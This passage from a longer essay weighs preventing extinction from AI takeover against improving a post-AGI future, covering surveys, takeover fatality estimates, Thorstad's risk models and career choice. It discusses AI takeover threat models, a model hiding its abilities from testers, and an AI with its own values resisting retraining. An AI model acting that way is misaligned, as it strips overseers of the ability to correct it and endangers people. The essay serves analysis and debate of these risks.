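Under this definition, work on pandemics could matter more than work on AI takeover. Andreas Mogensen suggested in the symposium that an engineered pandemic may be the main way intelligent life from Earth could die out, because it might leave no AI behind and humanlike intelligence might never evolve again. MacAskill thinks humanlike intelligence probably would evolve again. A commenter on Hutchinson's post asked whether MacAskill had allowed for mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. If such organisms killed most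 animals as well as people, fewer species would be left from which another civilisation could evolve.

We can learn little about literal extinction from the survey answers, because the question combined it with disempowerment. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers and analysed the answers of 1,580. Their median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which it drew the sample.

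The wording may have raised the estimates too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in an earlier round because many of its questions seemed to assume an existential threat (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Scientific American). If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the median is too high.

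In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of literal extinction within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*). The same month, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told Scripps News that he thinks the most likely outcome is the death of literally everyone (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

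Critics quoted in the same article ask how this would happen. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks an attempt to make a virus that could kill everyone would most likely fail, because making and spreading one takes many delicate steps. That is a good reason to doubt that today's AI could do it, but less reason to rule out that a superintelligence could if it were able to run its own laboratories.

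A newcomer doesn't need to settle all this before choosing a job. On the S-shaped curve, raising the estimated risk from 10% to 50% would less than triple a newcomer's estimated impact. Lowering it from 10% to 1% would matter more, because it would cut the estimated impact to about a ninth.

### Would an AI that took over kill everyone?

*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy all sentient life on Earth. Ryan Greenblatt accepts much of this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If AI systems had practically all the power and no reason to keep people alive, he expects everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart for materials.

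But he thinks an AI would need only a very weak reason to spare people, because keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. MacAskill likewise points out that all of present civilisation uses only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. An AI might have learned some slight concern for people in training. It might also want to study them, or to keep promises it made to human allies during the takeover, or it might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive.

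Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a weak motive of this kind, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough:

chance that a weak motive exists and is enough ≈ 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

An AI with only a weak motive to protect people might still fail to do so. It might be too impatient to wait even a month. If several AI systems were racing to expand and could not reach an agreement, any that slowed down to protect people might lose. An AI might also never act on this motive, just as large companies often neglect small, cheap tasks unrelated to their main business. Even if people did survive, they might have to live in shelters on a ruined planet.

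The takeover itself could kill many people as well. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, because people would have a better chance of stopping it. Adding up these dangers gives Greenblatt's estimate of human extinction if AI takes over:

15% (industrial growth) + 4% (an AI that wants people dead) + 5% (the takeover itself) ≈ 25%

He estimates that about 35% of people would die on average in the cases where humanity survives:

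expected share of people killed = 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.5

During the 2025 debate week, he put the chance of extinction given takeover at about one third. MacAskill thinks that if humanity loses power, it has perhaps an 80% chance or more of surviving beyond 2100. The two estimates are close, but they cover different events. MacAskill expects most people to be fairly content with how AI gains power in most of his scenarios, although he says his argument does not depend on this. Greenblatt excludes cases in which AI systems gain power by making deals with people and mostly keeping them. If MacAskill considered only hostile takeovers, he might be more pessimistic.

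Linch, who also commented on Hutchinson's post, finds a death rate of around 35% implausible. He thinks a takeover is more likely to kill fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. This is compatible with Greenblatt's average of 50%, because half of takeovers could kill nearly everyone and the other half hardly anyone. But if Linch is right, a government that prepared for a disaster with several billion survivors would be preparing for something unlikely.

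One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of his argument but gave only a 10–15% chance, instead of 85%, that an AI would care even a little about keeping people alive. Using the midpoint, 12.5%, lowers the chance that a weak motive exists and is enough to keep people alive from about 70% to 10%. The reader argued that developers would have to do very well at alignment to make an AI care about real people, and that an AI aligned that well would not take over. An AI that had learned a distorted version of human values might prefer to fill its computers with crude simulations of people who praised it.

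This objection is serious because training can easily produce a goal that only resembles the intended one. But the reader puts the chance that training would leave any real concern for people at about 1%, which seems too low for systems that have learned from so much human writing. Still, a system can copy human concern without having it, so 85% may be too high.

Greenblatt doesn't think the answer should change what most people do, because a takeover would be terrible even if everyone lived. On his figures, a programme that cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point would cut the risk of human extinction by only a quarter of a point. With 8.3 billion people alive, it would still save about 41 million lives on average. For someone whose main fear is that AI would control the long-term future, a low chance of extinction hardly weakens the case for preventing takeover.

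### A tiny change in a vast risk

An altruist can have a very strong case for trying to prevent extinction even if she would hardly change the risk. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves argue that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save far more lives on average than the best charities that distribute bed nets against malaria. This is how Pierson and Gibert summarise the argument in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their podcast.

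Most of those lives are in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million would save only about 83 of the people alive today, in expectation. But if humanity lasted another 200,000 years, as a typical mammal species might, with ten billion births each century, 20 trillion more people would be born. The same cut would then save 200,000 of their lives in expectation.

Saving people alive today may be enough reason to join a field of 1,100. In the earlier example, the person who joined cut the risk by 1 in 76,000. If the disaster would have killed everyone, she saved about 109,000 living people on average. Even if doubling the field cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, she would save more than 1,000, which is more than most doctors could hope to save in a career.

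This is a convincing reply to anyone who says that one more person is useless. But it doesn't show that she should choose extinction prevention over post-AGI work, because a tiny chance of permanently improving the whole future also looks enormously valuable when trillions of people benefit. To choose between the two, she needs to compare how large the chances are.

One more person might also increase the risk. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, told Pierson and Gibert that he doubts that extinction is very likely or that the work altruists fund does much to prevent it. He thinks some of that work has done harm, because lobbying about extinction provoked a backlash against all regulation of AI, helped to defeat a bill in California and left more immediate problems, such as fraud and faked pornography, without rules. California has since passed SB 53, so the backlash there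 did not last. But his example shows how a well-meant campaign could use up political support that a better one needed.

### Rescue is worth less if the danger continues

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out how much a rescue is worth if, as Ben Millwood warned, it only delays extinction. He begins with a model in which every century is worth *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in each century, and no other kind of catastrophe occurs:

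expected value of the future = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose someone halves the risk for this century alone. If the risk was 20%, the chance of surviving the century rises by 10 percentage points. Survivors get this century and a future worth four more, so the gain is 0.1 × 5*v*, or half a century of value. If the risk was 2%, the chance of survival rises by only one point, but survivors can expect 50 centuries of value, so the gain is again half a century. Removing the risk completely for one century is worth one extra century, however high the risk was.

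So people who think the risk is very high should not assume that reducing it is more valuable. In Thorstad's model, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a tenth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%. Even a programme that cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only about five ninths of a century.

The value of a rescue can become enormous if the "time of perils" hypothesis is true and the danger passes soon. The table gives the value, in centuries, of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%:

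| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk for a weekend and can expect a long life if she survives, so it makes sense for her to spend heavily on safety. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he may do better to enjoy the days he has.

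Thorstad doubts that the risk will soon fall far enough. Some people hope that a more united humanity would take better care of itself. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. A world government would therefore have at most 20 times as many lives to protect as any one of them, which is not enough to explain a thousandfold drop in risk. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, as they have on reducing pollution. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that could deflect an asteroid from the Earth could also push one towards it.

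But he leaves out the argument that matters most here, that AI itself could end the danger by putting civilisation under one authority able to manage every other risk. He says the question is too large for the paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, treats superintelligence as a risk people face once, during a transition, rather than every century. If people survive the transition, a benign superintelligence might then deal with the remaining threats.

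The reply also argues that Thorstad should allow for uncertainty about the risk. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% every year, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If it were 0.01%, the chance would be about 37%. Someone who found the two figures equally plausible should put the chance at about 18%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the lower figure is right.

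The reply puts the chance that something will make humanity safe for the long term at 5–10%. When a commenter asked why it was not 0.5% or 50%, the author called it a subjective judgement. Even 0.5% would undermine the result of Thorstad's simplest model. If long-term safety would give humanity another million centuries, a 0.5% chance of it is worth 5,000 centuries, compared with the four in his example. To keep his conclusion, Thorstad would need to be almost certain that humanity will never become safe, or refuse to let small chances of vast futures decide what people should do.

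In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) also argues that leading estimates greatly overstate the value of preventing extinction because of three common errors. One of these, which he discussed in the podcast, is ignoring background risk, the chance that something else will kill everyone even if altruists remove the danger they are working on.

Later risk lowers the value of both permanent reforms and extinction prevention, so Thorstad's argument does not favour reforms over prevention. In his simplest model, a reform that made every future century 10% better would be worth 4.9 centuries if the risk of extinction were 2% per century, but only 0.4 if it were 20%. Someone who expects the danger to continue has more reason to help people soon, as Thorstad thinks effective altruists have done through their work on poverty and global health. She might still do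 some post-AGI work, such as securing an income for people who lose their jobs to AI, because those people would benefit within a few years.

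## Do the two aims call for different work, and how do people divide their effort?

Some work helps both to prevent extinction (which here includes preventing AI takeover) and to prepare for a world where AGI is common, so altruists do not always have to choose between the two. Hutchinson gives two examples, a pause in AI development and good protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. A pause would give researchers more time to learn how to align AI, and lawmakers more time to decide who may command automated armies. Whistleblowers matter to both aims because outsiders can rarely see inside a company. Engineers need the same legal protection whether they discover that a model hides its abilities from testers or that their managers have trained a secret loyalty into it.

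MacAskill's model gives a rough idea of what such work is worth. Take S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, and suppose that a pause would raise S by one percentage point and F by half a point:

gain = (0.81 × 0.105) − (0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 0.005

About four fifths of the gain comes from the higher F, although the pause raised S by twice as many points as F. On these numbers, someone who campaigned for a pause only to keep people alive would do most of her good by improving the future. One contributor to EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* thought that work that both helps people survive and improves the future generally improves it more than work aimed only at improving it.

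jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, doubted that the debate was worth having at all, because few projects divide predictably between the two aims. jackva also feared that a public argument about trading extinction against other losses would alienate people who might otherwise support work on both. The first point is right about a lot of AI policy. But even a campaigner for a pause has to decide what should end it. If she cares only about takeover, it could end once researchers can show that their models are safe. If she also cares about coups, she would want laws against them in place first.

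### Work that serves mainly one aim

Some work mainly serves one of the two aims. A stockpile of protective equipment could keep people alive through an engineered pandemic, but it would hardly affect who governs them afterwards. A treaty on who may claim asteroids could shape the distribution of power for a very long time.

Hutchinson finds a similar division within AI work. An altruist mainly worried about extinction should focus more on misaligned AI than on people misusing AI, because human rulers usually have a use for other humans, while an AI with alien goals may not.

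The two dangers can also make each other worse. Bella, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, suggested that a dictator might hand more and more control to the AI that kept him in power, which would make an AI takeover more likely to succeed or make it happen sooner. If so, someone who prevents a dictatorship also helps prevent a takeover, even if she never thinks about alignment.

### One AI project or several?

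The aims conflict when a measure that makes AI safer also makes somebody more powerful. For example, a government could merge competing AI companies into one tightly controlled project. Developers would no longer have to skimp on safety tests to stay ahead of each other, and there would be fewer sites to secure against theft. But whoever ran the project would control the only advanced AI in the country, and no rival company would have a comparable system to detect or resist a coup.

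The figures below are invented, and a future after AI takeover counts as worthless.

| | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI takeover | 20% | 15% |
| Chance that a few people seize power, if AI does not | 10% | 20% |
| Value of the future if nobody seizes power | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Value of the future if a few people do | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Expected value | 0.088 | 0.085 |

The single project makes takeover less likely but still comes out slightly worse. It would have to bring the chance of takeover below 12% to be the better choice. But if the future under a small ruling group were worth 0.06 instead of 0.02, the single project would be better, at 0.0918 compared with 0.0912. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about the merger, because one of them expects dictators to waste more of the future.

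A merger might not reduce the risk of takeover. A project with everyone's chips and staff might advance faster than any of the companies would have, and rival countries might speed up in response. If the project's engineers relied on a faulty safety method, no competitor would be using a different one. But a government could reduce the risk of a coup by giving outside inspectors access, or by requiring several institutions to approve each important use of the AI, so who controls the project may matter as much as how many projects there are.

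### Should AI only obey?

An AI that does whatever its owner says is fairly easy to correct, because engineers who find a fault can tell it to stop and then retrain it. An AI with firm values of its own might resist, because retraining could make it act against those values. But the obedient AI would also help its owner rig an election, which an AI with its own values might refuse to do.

Suppose that obedient AI carries a 5% chance of takeover and an 8% chance of a coup, and that AI with its own values carries an 8% chance of takeover and a 3% chance of a coup. Let *c* be the loss from a coup as a fraction of the loss from a takeover:

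expected loss with obedient AI = 5 + 8*c*

expected loss with AI that has its own values = 8 + 3*c*

An obedient AI and an AI with its own values are equally good choices when *c* is 0.6. In the table above, a coup reduces the value of the future from 0.12 to 0.02, which is 83% of the loss from a takeover. That makes *c* about 0.83, so AI with its own values would be the better choice. If the future after a coup were worth 0.06, *c* would be 0.5 and obedience would be better. Whether to merge the projects depends on how bad human dictators would be, and how much an AI should obey can depend on this too.

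Developers could try to combine the advantages by training an AI to refuse to take part in a coup but never to resist when people shut it down or retrain it. Plotters would lose its help, and it would not be allowed to fight anyone. However, an owner who wanted a coup could retrain the AI until it stopped refusing, so the compromise works only if somebody else has to approve changes to the AI.

Another contributor to the EA Forum's debate-week page wanted AI that would serve a group instead of one owner. The AI would work out a bargain that gave each member as much as possible of what they cared about most. This approach would depend less on the AI's own values and leave no single person in charge. But someone would still have to decide who belongs to the group, and a bargain among a company's directors would protect nobody else.

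### What happens when the estimates are combined?

For work that serves mainly one aim, a newcomer can compare the two fields by putting the earlier estimates together:

advantage of post-AGI work = (scale ratio × neglectedness ratio) ÷ (how many times less tractable it is)

A result above 1 favours post-AGI work. The table shows where the two kinds of work are equally good.

| Post-AGI work has this many times the scale | It is this many times more neglected | It loses if it is more than this many times less tractable |
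|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 36 | 10 | 360 |
| 1.9 | 10 | 19 |
| 1.9 | 2 | about 4 |

The last row combines the lowest scale ratio that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable with the assumption that post-AGI work is only twice as neglected. MacAskill thinks post-AGI work is 10 to 100 times less tractable. If so, it would still be much more valuable in the first three rows, but extinction prevention would be roughly 3 to 26 times more valuable in the last, so people can favor either aim without holding an extreme view.

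Multiplying guesses also makes the errors larger. If each of the three ratios is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 54, so an estimated 100-fold advantage is much weaker evidence than it looks.

The errors may not be independent, either. If people avoid a problem because they see nothing useful to do, high neglectedness is a sign of low tractability, and someone who estimates the two separately will be too optimistic.

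The ratios also have to describe the same problem. MacAskill's scale ratio of about 100 is for Flourishing as a whole, so it can't be combined with his separate guess about how neglected power concentration is. If power concentration accounts for a tenth of what is at stake in Flourishing, its scale ratio is about 10, and using 100 would overstate the case for working on it tenfold.

Averaging ratios can mislead. Suppose post-AGI work is equally likely to be 100 times better than extinction prevention or 100 times worse. The average ratio is (100 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or about 50, in favour of post-AGI work. But if we divide the other way round, extinction prevention is about 50 times better on average, so the same beliefs support opposite conclusions. A newcomer can avoid this by estimating how much good each job would do in each case, using the same units, then averaging the estimates for each job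 before comparing them.

A correct comparison of two fields may not apply to the particular job someone is offered. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) invited people to explain their votes in the debate week. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that he was optimistic about the very best projects for improving the future, but expected most of the work people would actually do for this purpose to be confused or doomed. He thought this was less true of AI safety. The case for post-AGI work is much stronger for a newcomer who can join one of the best projects than for one who would join an average project.

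### Who wants what?

Many people who put survival first do so because they think it is more tractable. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Linch also gave tractability as his main reason. Tremlett shared this doubt and was also uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists. He wrote that a vision he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today.

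Others put survival first because they think the danger is great and close. Greg Colbourn thought extinction within five years was more likely than not without further intervention, and expected many of his opponents to change sides if they came to agree with that estimate. Robi Rahman argued that some new technologies are most dangerous in their early years, so people should survive those years first and improve the future later. He acknowledged a weakness in this argument, since superintelligence might settle the future's values in the same early period.

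On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that everyone has a reason to worry about extinction, while few people think about how to reach a worthwhile future. When OllieBase objected that nearly all political movements already think about this, Shiller replied that they mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years. He thought far fewer people were considering how to manage once AGI is common than how to reach that point. Several other voters opposed the survival side because they feared that a surviving civilisation would cause enormous suffering, especially among animals or digital minds.

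Cameron Holmes took a middle position. He compared alignment to an exam in which the core questions determine whether people survive and the bonus questions determine whether they flourish. He guessed that 1–5% of current effort went to the bonus questions and thought 5–20% might be sensible. That would still leave at least 80% for survival, but it could mean the next person should work on flourishing. Colbourn replied that there are no bonus questions, because people who got them wrong would still die, just more slowly.

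MacAskill, who considers the two aims comparable in priority, made the most detailed proposal for dividing effort. In October 2025, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he urged the movement to take on the whole transition to a post-AGI society, alongside its existing work on AI safety, pandemics, poverty and animals. As well as about 15% of people working outside the established causes, he wanted:

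- perhaps 30% or more of the movement's teaching material to cover those newer areas
- about half of its public debate online to concern the transition
- half or more of its members to keep the newer areas in mind as something they might move into within a few years

He thinks people who enter these areas are generally more valuable than additional technical safety researchers. But he rejects going "all in", and admits that his case may look very weak to someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely. He reports that some people who think takeover is much more likely than he does still agree, to varying degrees, that the other problems matter.

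Hutchinson ended her post undecided. She now gives somewhat more priority than before to dangers that would leave humanity alive, but she still doubts that extreme concentration of power is a danger comparable to AI takeover. She also worried that she had changed her mind partly by deferring to the mood around her, without fully understanding the reasons for it.

### What can votes and surveys tell us?

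The debate week's vote is poor evidence of which jobs people favour, because voters used the same answer to express different views. William Kiely agreed fairly strongly that survival should come first, but he ignored Tremlett's definition of extinction, which excluded humanity's replacement by AI. Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing, but would have leaned towards agreeing if the statement had compared existential risk with helping people to thrive. The debate-week page included a prediction that few people who properly understood the statement would agree with it, since most AI safety work fell on the other side.

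A smaller survey asked a clearer question. In February 2026, MacAskill asked people at the Existential Security Summit to rank nine problems, imagining that they had to assign one highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. Sixteen people answered. Their combined ranking was:

| Rank | Problem |
|---|---|
| 1 | Concentration of human power through AI |
| 2 | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
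| 3 (tied) | AI's effects on reasoning, coordination and decisions |
| 3 (tied) | Post-AGI governance |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | AI character |
| 7 | Wellbeing and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other) |
| 9 | Space governance |

These people favoured some kinds of post-AGI work over others. They ranked power concentration first, but put AI rights and space governance, two of MacAskill's main examples of neglected problems, near the bottom. Biological risks, which are perhaps the most closely connected to extinction, came fifth.

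Sixteen answers are weak evidence about altruists in general, and MacAskill warned that the people who chose to fill in the form were probably not typical even of those at the summit. He combined their rankings using Borda scores, which can hide disagreement. With nine options, these usually give 8 points to a first choice, 7 to a second, and so on down to 0. If half of the 16 people had ranked misaligned AI first and the other half fifth, it would have scored 96, less than the 112 for a problem that everyone ranked second.

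The question also left out personal fit and whether jobs exist, which most people need to know when they choose a job. Hardly anyone could work productively on all nine problems, and some may have no employers.

### Why did priorities change?

Longtermists now worry more about concentrated power, but better arguments may not be the main reason. Hutchinson points out that the argument for making good futures much better was already circulating in the late 2010s, so it can't easily explain why people who had read it then changed their views recently.

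Hutchinson points to the political advantages of a broad coalition, and also suggests that events made the danger of concentrated power more vivid. OpenAI and Google DeepMind talked a great deal about keeping the world safe when they were founded, but the later turnover of OpenAI's board made it obvious to many people how much some of those in charge seemed to want power. The United States also became more divided, so protecting democracy felt more urgent. She worries that people may have reacted strongly to things they should have expected.

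Hutchinson's commenters offered other explanations. Ben Millwood had started with simple stories in which an all-powerful AI kills everyone, but came to worry about more kinds of disaster as he thought through the details, and he wondered if the community had done the same. Jordan Arel suspected that some people who worked on extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists. Suppose 70 out of 100 longtermists focus on extinction, and 40 of those 70 drop the label. The share of longtermists who focus on extinction then falls from 70% to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. This may explain part of the general impression, but Hutchinson said she had in mind people who had kept the label for years and changed what they worked on.

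The new priorities may still be right, but if people adopted them from one another, their popularity is weak evidence for them. A newcomer would learn more by asking a few of these people what changed their minds.

### How skills and dates change a person's choice

A person's skills can easily outweigh a moderate difference in value between the two fields. Suppose an average newcomer would do four times as much good in post-AGI work as in alignment. A machine-learning engineer who would be ten times as productive in alignment as in drafting treaties would still do 2.5 times as much good in alignment. A constitutional lawyer's skills would favor post-AGI work instead. Seth Herd, who voted for the survival side, noted that the social problems call for many skills that alignment researchers typically lack. That is a reason for alignment researchers to stay in their field and for altruists to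 recruit lawyers, economists and diplomats.

Few organisations can yet employ people on post-AGI problems, so MacAskill expects most interested people to follow other careers for now and switch when the field is ready. The situation reminds him of work on AI takeover and biological risks around 2014. People who can found an organisation or choose their own research questions could start immediately, but those who need a manager and a salary may have to wait.

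Suppose a graduate could either take an AI safety job today and do one unit of good a year until AGI arrives, or study space law for three years and then do three units a year until the same date. Whether she should study first depends on when she expects AGI.

| AGI arrives in | Safety job now | Space law after three years of study |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 0 |
| 4.5 years | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 10 | 21 |

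If she thinks three years and ten years are equally likely, the safety job does 6.5 units of good on average and the law degree does 10.5, so she should study, even though there is an even chance she will qualify too late to do any good. The example leaves out any good she could do after AGI arrives, which might be a lot for a lawyer if institutions are still open to change.

A movement can spread its people across several possible arrival dates for AI, which one person cannot do. In early 2026, a contributor to *Propose a debate topic I'll run one* complained that effective altruists had gone too far in preparing for early AI, with "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". The contributor argued that even if their central estimate of the date was right, they were doing too little work for the half of cases in which AI comes later. If so, a graduate willing to train for several years may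 be more useful than one more person ready to start at once.

MacAskill also thinks there is a reasonable chance that nobody will build better-than-human AI within ten years. Progress would then probably slow, because investment could not keep growing at its recent pace. He treats his own focus on the transition as a five-year plan. Someone less sure of her future than he is of his might prefer skills that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as knowing how courts restrain a government that breaks the law.
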